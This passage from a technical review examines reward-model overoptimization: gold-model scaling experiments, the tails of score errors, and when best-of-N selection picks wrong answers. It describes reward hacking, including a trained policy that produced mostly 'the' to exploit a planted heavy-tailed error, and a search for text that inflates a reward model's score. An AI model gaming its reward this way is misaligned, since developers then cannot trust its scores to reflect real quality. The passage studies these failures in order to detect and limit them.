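| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 points | +8.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer alone | 58.1% | −3.1 points | −2.6 points | 4 | 6.0 points (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Question masked | 69.8% | +4.9 points | +6.7 points | 96 | 0.8 points (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Questions shuffled | 61.3% | +2.3 points | +2.4 points | 16 | 1.0 points (−1.4 to 3.4) |

The answer-only condition also changed the answer's role. Chat-based reward models are designed to score a user's message followed by an assistant's reply, but this condition, unlike the masked one, presented the answer as the user's message. Gui and colleagues conclude that this change of role is an important confound, and that the missing question alone cannot explain the failure. Poor ranking doesn't fully explain it either, since Tulu-3 ranked only 56.9 per cent of pairs correctly on GSM8K answers without the questions,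 yet had no clear downturn there.

In every row of the table, the accuracy of the top-scoring answers rises or falls with the share that contain a boxed result. The checking program looks for that box, so answers without one are likely to count as wrong even if their mathematics is correct. Missing boxes could account for most of the 3.1-point shortfall in the failing condition. Gui and colleagues only describe the difference in boxes, and nobody has checked by hand how many of the answers without boxes were wrong.

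Whatever its cause, this failure has little to do with the far tail. The best N, calculated exactly, is 3, which corresponds to a turning point near the 75th percentile of scores. The share of wrong answers starts to rise in the top quarter of scores, where a modest random sample of labels would include many wrong answers.

### A large reward model as the gold standard

The best-known experiment with a defined true value is older than all of these. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true value changes as a developer optimizes a reward model harder. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they defined true value as the score of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early assistant.

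Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They used the same gold model throughout. They held the amount of data and the language model fixed when they varied the proxy's size, and their main comparison of different amounts of data used a proxy with 12 million parameters. Because the labels followed the gold score exactly, the error is the difference between two reward models and includes no rater mistakes.

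They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. For best-of-N the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d is 2.4 at N = 1,000 and 3.2 at N = 60,000. The gold score, measured from its starting level, closely followed

d·(α − β·d) for best-of-N and d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it in a new experiment up to N = 60,000.

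Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell later and more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

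### Why gold scores can fall when the scores have light tails

The proxy scores in this experiment grew roughly in proportion to d at high divergences. Normally distributed scores would grow this way under best-of-N, because d is close to √(log N) and the largest of N normal draws also grows like √(log N). Between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000, d grows by 30 per cent, while the largest of N draws from a heavy-tailed power law with index 3 grows nearly fourfold. A straight line did not predict the proxy scores well enough for extrapolation, but gold scores fell even though nothing in the growth of the proxy scores suggests a heavy tail.

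Gao and colleagues recognized that the simplest model, in which value and error are independent and normal, cannot produce this result, because the expected gold score then always rises with the proxy score. They think the gold score falls mainly because selection leads to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. If value levels off beyond some length while the proxy keeps rewarding more, the error grows with length, so value and error are not independent.

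The later simulations show that light-tailed errors are enough to make selection fail. Selection failed in Gui and colleagues' simulations when bad outputs had the widest errors, and in Yano and colleagues' when wrong answers had the wider spread, although no distribution in these cases had a heavy tail.

However, true value can fall over the range that developers use even when the error is independent of it. The theorems for light tails describe the limit of infinitely hard selection, and the value-given-score curve can dip long before that. Suppose half of all answers are right, and the error is independent of whether an answer is right. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 for 99 per cent of answers and 3 for the remaining 1 per cent, so its tail is light. About 99 per cent of answers that score 2 are right, but only 60 per cent of those that score 4, because nearly all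 scores that high come from the wide errors. The share climbs back to 90 per cent only at a score of about 20. Best-of-N is right about 96 per cent of the time at N = 20, 66 per cent at N = 1,000, and still less than 80 per cent at N = 1,000,000, so the recovery that the theorems predict comes far too late to matter in practice.

These two explanations differ in how far true value can fall. If error and value are independent, selection can never push average true value below its starting level. The fitted formula for best-of-N crosses that level at d = α/β and keeps falling. Measured gold scores below the starting level would prove that error and value are dependent, but extrapolating the fitted curve does not prove it. None of these papers tests the explanations on the outputs of Gao and colleagues, so the reconciliation remains an inference about their data.

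### Later versions of the experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its gold standard is how often GPT-4 prefers the trained model's answer to one from the dataset. The formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse, which suggests that these methods exploit other features besides length.

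Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used larger models. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. The gain over random choice grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The trend persisted when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

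Aouad and colleagues' explanation assumes that true value is normally distributed. In their model, M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, and the best of n normal draws grows like √(log n). The same reasoning would suggest growth like log M if gold scores had an exponential tail, and like M^(1/a) if they had a power-law tail with index a. The fits therefore provide some indirect evidence about the tail of true value, as the gold model measures it. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, log M 99.0 per cent and √M only 80.3 per cent. This counts against a power law with an index near 2 but hardly separates a normal tail from an exponential one. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. Aouad and colleagues did not test smaller powers of M, which would correspond to power laws with larger indices.

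These results concern the height of the peak. They do not show how far gold scores fall after it, so they neither confirm nor contradict the downturn that Gao and colleagues found.

### From a defined truth to a real one

When the true value is known, an experimenter can calculate every error exactly and change one cause at a time. Gui and colleagues used this control to show that proxies with the same correlation succeed or fail depending on which outputs have the widest errors. But they chose the error distributions themselves, so the 24 downturns in their 54 main cells don't measure how often real reward models fail.

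A gold model makes the errors more like real ones, because both it and the proxy are trained networks. But comparing the proxy with the gold score still misses any difference between that score and what people want, including errors that the two models share. Gao and colleagues call the gap between labels and human intent the main limitation of their work. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on those people's choices could reward the same trick, and a proxy that agreed with it would appear to have no error.

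## Measurements on existing reward models

Kwa and colleagues made an early attempt to find out whether real reward models have heavy tails. They chose two open models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench: an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They had the models' scores but no gold labels, so their evidence about the error X is indirect.

### Scores of random and generated text

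Both reward models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) picked uniformly at random. The paper's text names Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer, but its plots show Starling's scores. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, which Llama 7B-chat wrote after five random starting tokens.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the sorted scores against the values that a normal or an exponential distribution would give. Pythia's scores of random text and Starling's scores of Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores of random text were harder to classify. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and an outlier in the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 at high thresholds but fluctuated at lower ones.

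The Hill estimate of 0.20 is consistent with a light tail, as reported, but also with a heavy one. A power law with index 5 would give 0.20, and the top 1 per cent of a light-tailed exponential sample gives a similar 0.18. A generalized Pareto fit would have been more informative. It needs about 180 exceedances to distinguish a shape of 0.2 from 0, and the top 1 per cent of 30,000 scores supplies 300.

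Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the scores of Llama's text, since Llama is a more reasonable starting point for training than a model that picks tokens at random. But nearly all random text is gibberish, so its true value hardly varies and the differences between its scores are almost entirely error. The ambiguous plot of random-text scores is therefore more direct evidence about Starling's errors, though on text that no developer would select from.

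They conclude that the two models are consistent with light-tailed error. That conclusion requires error to be independent of true value, or true value to have a lower bound. The sample also limits the conclusion. A failure that affects fewer than about one output in 5,000 could be absent from the 16,000 outputs sampled, and none of these outputs answered a user's question.

### A search for high scores

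Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search that changed sequences step by step to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24. Llama assigns it a log-probability of −1,339.7, or roughly one chance in 24,000 for each of its 133 tokens.

Suppose a policy outputs this sequence 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence from Llama is about 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7), or 13.35. The paper gives the gain in average score as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.0257, but the product is actually 0.0190. The printed result is correct only if Llama's average score is −0.3329, not +0.3329, though the gain is tiny either way.

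For the same KL divergence, a developer could restrict the policy to the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs. If scores are normal, those outputs lie nearly five standard deviations above the mean. A sequence as improbable as the one the search found would need a score above 1,300 to raise the average score by even one point per unit of KL divergence. The search therefore found nothing like the theorem on heavy tails describes, where enormous scores add little KL divergence.

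However, the search could examine only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a better search might find a heavy tail. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward models, whose overoptimization Gao and colleagues had documented, might have heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

Since neither model clearly had a heavy tail, they built a reward with heavy-tailed error to test how it would affect training. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and formed a proxy score by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained Pythia 1B on the proxy with reinforcement learning, adjusting the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target of 0.5. The text was still readable midway through training, but later it consisted largely of "the", and the proxy score exceeded a billion.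 So training can find policies that exploit heavy-tailed error despite a KL penalty, at least when the error is easy to exploit and the reward is uncapped.

### Selecting by the tail of the scores

Three papers from 2026 use the distribution of scores to decide how to select an answer or how many to draw. Worlds A and B show that no such rule can be right in general, but one may work well if its assumption usually holds.

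*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautiously it selects an answer for each prompt. It estimates the tail of the scores with the Hill estimator, then selects boldly when the tail is light and cautiously when it is heavy. At the bold extreme it uses soft best-of-N, which picks an answer with probability proportional to e^(U/λ) and becomes ordinary best-of-N as λ falls to 0. At the cautious extreme, the probability grows only in proportion to the score.

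They justify this with an upper limit on the loss of true value. If selection gives each answer a weight w, the possible damage from errors is at most proportional to

ε·√E[w²] / E[w],

where ε is the root-mean-square error of the scores. The ratio grows as the weights become more unequal, so bold selection is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by more than this. The tail of the scores determines the ratio, but not ε, which is 1 in world A, where true value has the heavy tail, and 1.73 in world B, where the error does.

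The paper's formal definition of a heavy tail also differs from the usual one. Hsu and colleagues rescale scores to between 0 and 1 and assume that the distance between a score and 1 is below u with probability u^(1/κ). They call the tail heavy when κ is large, which means that many answers score close to the maximum. They urge caution because chasing extreme scores is dangerous, but under their definition a single extreme score makes the tail look lighter.

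For example, if 63 scores are spread evenly between 0 and 3, κ is about 1 after rescaling. If one answer that scores 40 is added and the scores are rescaled so that 40 becomes 1, the other 63 fall below 0.08 and give a κ of about 0.04. A rule that used this definition literally would select more boldly because of the outlier, whether the answer was really that good or the reward model had scored it wrongly.

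Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, with several combinations of language model and reward model. Their assumption may therefore hold often enough to be useful. But Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy tail in the pooled scores is no reason for caution when it comes from the correct answers.

### Guessing which scores belong to right answers

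Yano and colleagues try to recover the missing labels from the scores. Once they have at least 32 answers to a problem, they fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and assume that the group with the higher mean contains the right answers. If the other group has the wider spread, a wrong answer should eventually score highest. In that case, they stop sampling once the number of answers reaches the catch-up point from their formula, and output the highest-scoring answer so far.

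The test used 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The problems came from school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. The table gives the percentage of correct selections for four reward models. "Failing cases" are those in which stronger selection lowers accuracy.

| Reward model | All cases, N = 32 | All cases, N = 8,192 | All cases, early stopping | Failing cases, N = 32 | Failing cases, N = 8,192 | Failing cases, early stopping | Answers saved |
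|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 33.1 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 25.2 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 33.5 | 39.5 | 39.4 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 28% |
| Ai2 Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32% |

Early stopping saved between a fifth and a third of the answers with almost no loss of accuracy overall. In the failing cases it gained 2 to 6 points, but using N = 32 would have done better. Accuracy in those cases looks so low at N = 8,192 partly because of how they were chosen. A sample of 8,192 from 10,000 answers includes the highest-scoring one 82 per cent of the time, so accuracy at that N depends mostly on one answer per case. In the failing cases, that answer tends to be wrong.

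The labels also show how often the rule's assumption fails. Wrong answers had the higher average score in 11.1 per cent of cases, which fall into two groups:

- In 1.4 per cent of all cases, the right answers had the lower average but the wider spread. The rule may then stop before they can win.
- In the other 9.7 per cent, the wrong answers had the higher average and a spread at least as wide. Accuracy falls as N grows, but the rule takes the wrong answers for the right ones and keeps sampling.

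In the earlier example with a narrow group of scores around 3 and a wide group around 0, the first mistake can greatly reduce accuracy. If the wide group is right, accuracy is only 21 per cent when the rule stops at about N = 90, and further draws would have raised it towards 100.

Yano and colleagues suggest stopping early only when the two means differ by at least 1. This reduces the share of cases in which stopping could do harm from 1.4 to 0.4 per cent, while keeping about four fifths of the cases in which stopping should help.

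These percentages describe the actual groups of right and wrong answers, but don't show that the fitted mixture finds those groups. If a reward model gives higher scores to long answers, for example, the mixture might separate long answers from short ones instead.

### Treating the score as the goal

In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) predict how high the best score will rise if a developer draws many more answers. They assume that the upper tail of the scores follows a normal distribution, whatever the shape of the rest. They illustrate this with two unfinished solutions to one competition problem. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct completed each of them 5,000 times, and a Skywork reward model scored the results. The bulk of the scores had an irregular distribution, but the upper tail followed a parabola on a logarithmic scale,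 as a normal density does.

Their method calculates the mean and variance of the highest scores in a small sample and finds the normal distribution whose tail would have the same mean and variance. If that distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the predicted best score is μ + σ·E(N), where E(N) is the average maximum of N standard normal draws. If the tail is normal, the prediction error scales as √(log N / m), where m is the size of the small sample.

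A search algorithm then uses these predictions. It generates several partial answers, completes each a few times and predicts the best score each could reach. It gives all the remaining draws to the most promising one. Li and colleagues report that it scores higher than best-of-N with the same amount of computation.

This method aims only for a higher score, so it treats every high-scoring output as good. Suppose the completions of one partial answer have true values with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. Their predicted best score at N = 1,000 is about 4.2. The completions of another partial answer are all worth 0, but their scores contain normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, so their predicted best score is about 6.5. The algorithm uses its budget on the second partial answer and returns a completion worth 0.

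The method can also miss excellent outputs. If one completion in 10,000 is a discovery, a sample of a few hundred will probably contain none, and a normal tail fitted to that sample won't account for it. The method can miss equally rare blunders for the same reason.

### Right and wrong answers in public data

Labels let researchers check where high scores are wrong. Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. It covers competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), broad multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and instructions that a program can check (IFEval). They paired each of the five tasks with each of 13 trained reward models, giving 65 cells.

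In each cell, they compared the accuracy of the top eighth of answers to a prompt (the four with the highest scores) with the average accuracy of all 32. The top eighth was less accurate than average in six cells, all on MBPP+. None of the 13 reward models failed this way on the other four tasks.

Some failures in code were large. With Starling-7B, accuracy at N = 32 was 16.5 points lower than with a single random answer. The loss was 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B, so even a very large reward model could fail. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy rose slightly at N = 2 and then fell 5.9 points by N = 32 (interval 1.8 to 10.0). For two other models, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, but there was no clear loss that a limit on N could prevent.

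Starling-7B appears to be the model whose scores on Llama's text looked normally distributed to Kwa and colleagues. The two results don't contradict each other, because Kwa and colleagues scored different text. But together they show that a developer who wants to select programs can learn little from a light-tailed histogram.

Gui and colleagues describe some features of the high-scoring wrong programs but don't claim to know the cause. They also found that the risk depends on the combination of language model and reward model, so a reward model that fails on one language model's programs may work on another's.

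### Predicting where a limit on N helps

Gui and colleagues then tested whether a developer could detect such failures in advance. They split the prompts in each cell into two halves. If the top eighth was worse than average in one half, they used that half to choose a maximum N and measured the benefit of that limit in the other half. They then swapped the halves, which made 130 tests in total. A limit clearly helped in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA.

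They compared three warning signs. The AUC in the table is the probability that a warning sign ranks a randomly chosen test in which a limit helped as riskier than a randomly chosen one in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. Average precision measures how well a warning sign puts the rare positive tests, those in which a limit helped, at the top of the list. Guessing gives 0.069, the share of positive tests.

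| Warning sign | Needs labels | AUC (95% interval) | Average precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy in the top eighth | yes | 0.983 (0.954 to 0.998) | 0.825 (0.449 to 0.973) |
| Low share of pairs ranked correctly | yes | 0.972 (0.927 to 0.995) | 0.747 (0.337 to 0.953) |
| Wide spread in the tail of the scores | no | 0.355 (0.133 to 0.589) | 0.057 (0.026 to 0.117) |

The only warning sign that used no labels did no better than guessing. This is direct evidence against judging reward models by the tail of their scores, but it comes from one measure of spread and only nine positive tests. It does not test Hsu and colleagues' rule, because the public data lacked the answer probabilities and score range needed for a fair comparison.

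Accuracy in the top eighth did only slightly better than ordinary ranking accuracy, and the difference could be due to chance. The gap was small largely because ranking accuracy is bound to reveal the kind of failure found in these data. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, accuracy fell from the first extra draw, which happens only if wrong programs outscore right ones at least half the time. The two measures would differ most for a reward model that ranks nearly all pairs correctly but fails in its top 1 per cent, and PPE's pools are too small to isolate such a failure.

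The AUC values are also high partly because the failures are concentrated in one task. Flagging every MBPP+ test and nothing else would have given an AUC of 0.87. All 13 reward models scored the same programs, so their failures are not independent, and the intervals in the table are probably too narrow.

Limiting N raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points over the 65 cells (interval 0.19 to 1.68). Nearly all of this came from the six cells with a bad top eighth, where the gain was 9.2 points. A softer rule, which favours high-ranking answers without always taking the top one, gained the same amount in these cells, so the limit is no more accurate than the softer rule. However, the test used for the limit identifies which task and reward model have the problem.

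### What 32 answers cannot show

These results apply only up to N = 32. Just 3 per cent of pools of 32 contain an answer from the top thousandth of scores, so a failure confined to those scores would lower the measured accuracy of the top rank by at most 3 points. The same failure would affect most selections at N = 1,000.

Adding more prompts makes the estimate of average accuracy at each of the 32 ranks more precise, but it doesn't show how accuracy changes within the highest rank. Gui and colleagues therefore leave N at 32 in the cells without a warning and claim nothing about larger values of N.

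### Pools of 10,000 answers

Yano and colleagues scored pools about 300 times larger. They report score statistics for six reward models on three sets of answers: Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K (school mathematics), its answers to MATH, and the weaker Pythia-12B's answers to MATH. Right answers had the higher average score in all 18 combinations of reward model and answer set, and wrong answers had the larger score variance in 16.

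The same pattern appears within single problems. In 71 per cent of cases, right answers had a higher average score but wrong answers had a wider spread of scores. Wrong answers had the wider spread in about 80 per cent of cases overall, including those where they also had the higher average. If scores were normally distributed, hard selection would eventually fail in all of these cases. Yano and colleagues take the pattern as possible evidence that reward hacking is frequent in practice.

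Measured accuracy suggests a milder problem. For the four reward models in the earlier table, average accuracy was still 3 to 6 points higher at N = 8,192 than at N = 32, a modest gain from 256 times as many answers.

Part of the explanation may be that wrong answers take over only at a much larger N. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on Pythia's answers, the two variances are 19 and 20, and the formula puts the catch-up point beyond 10^80. But for the smallest Skywork model on GSM8K it gives about 280, well within the range of the data. (These are rough figures, because the published means and variances summarize many problems.)

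The shape of the scores probably matters more in such cases. In 10 of the 12 combinations that use Llama's answers, the scores of wrong answers are skewed to the left. Much of their variance comes from very low scores, which never win a best-of-N selection. When a distribution is skewed, a large variance is weak evidence about its upper tail, and the normal formula doesn't account for this.

Yano and colleagues also tested which distributions fit the scores of Pythia's answers. For the smallest Skywork model, a normal distribution passed the test on 45 per cent of problems for right answers and 23 per cent for wrong ones. A skewed normal distribution passed on 65 and 43 per cent. Student's t-distribution, which allows heavy tails on both sides, passed on 44 and 27 per cent, about the same as the normal distribution.

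The wrong answers matter most here because their scores show the error directly. Allowing for skew improved the fit far more than allowing for symmetric heavy tails did. This is only mild evidence against heavy-tailed error in that model, because the test measures fit across the whole distribution and the top 1 per cent has little effect on the result.

Gui and colleagues found that failures are rare, while Yano and colleagues suspect that they are common, but the two groups counted different things. A cell in PPE averages over all the prompts in a task, so it can show no failure even when selection fails on many individual problems, as long as it succeeds on more. That average is what a developer needs to set one N for a whole task. Knowing where selection fails would help a developer who can choose N for each problem, but the scores alone don't reliably identify those problems.

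### Uncapped outcomes

None of these studies measured the tails of both true value and error on the same outputs. Kwa et al., Hsu et al. and Li et al. examined the tails of scores. Gui et al. and Yano et al. had labels, but these only marked answers as right or wrong, so true value had no long tail to estimate.

For that reason, the public data also can't show whether a reward model recognizes exceptional work. A program that passes its tests counts as 1 whether it is ordinary or exceptional. The experiments with gold reward models pair every proxy score with an open-ended number, but that number comes from another model, so its highest values may be errors too.
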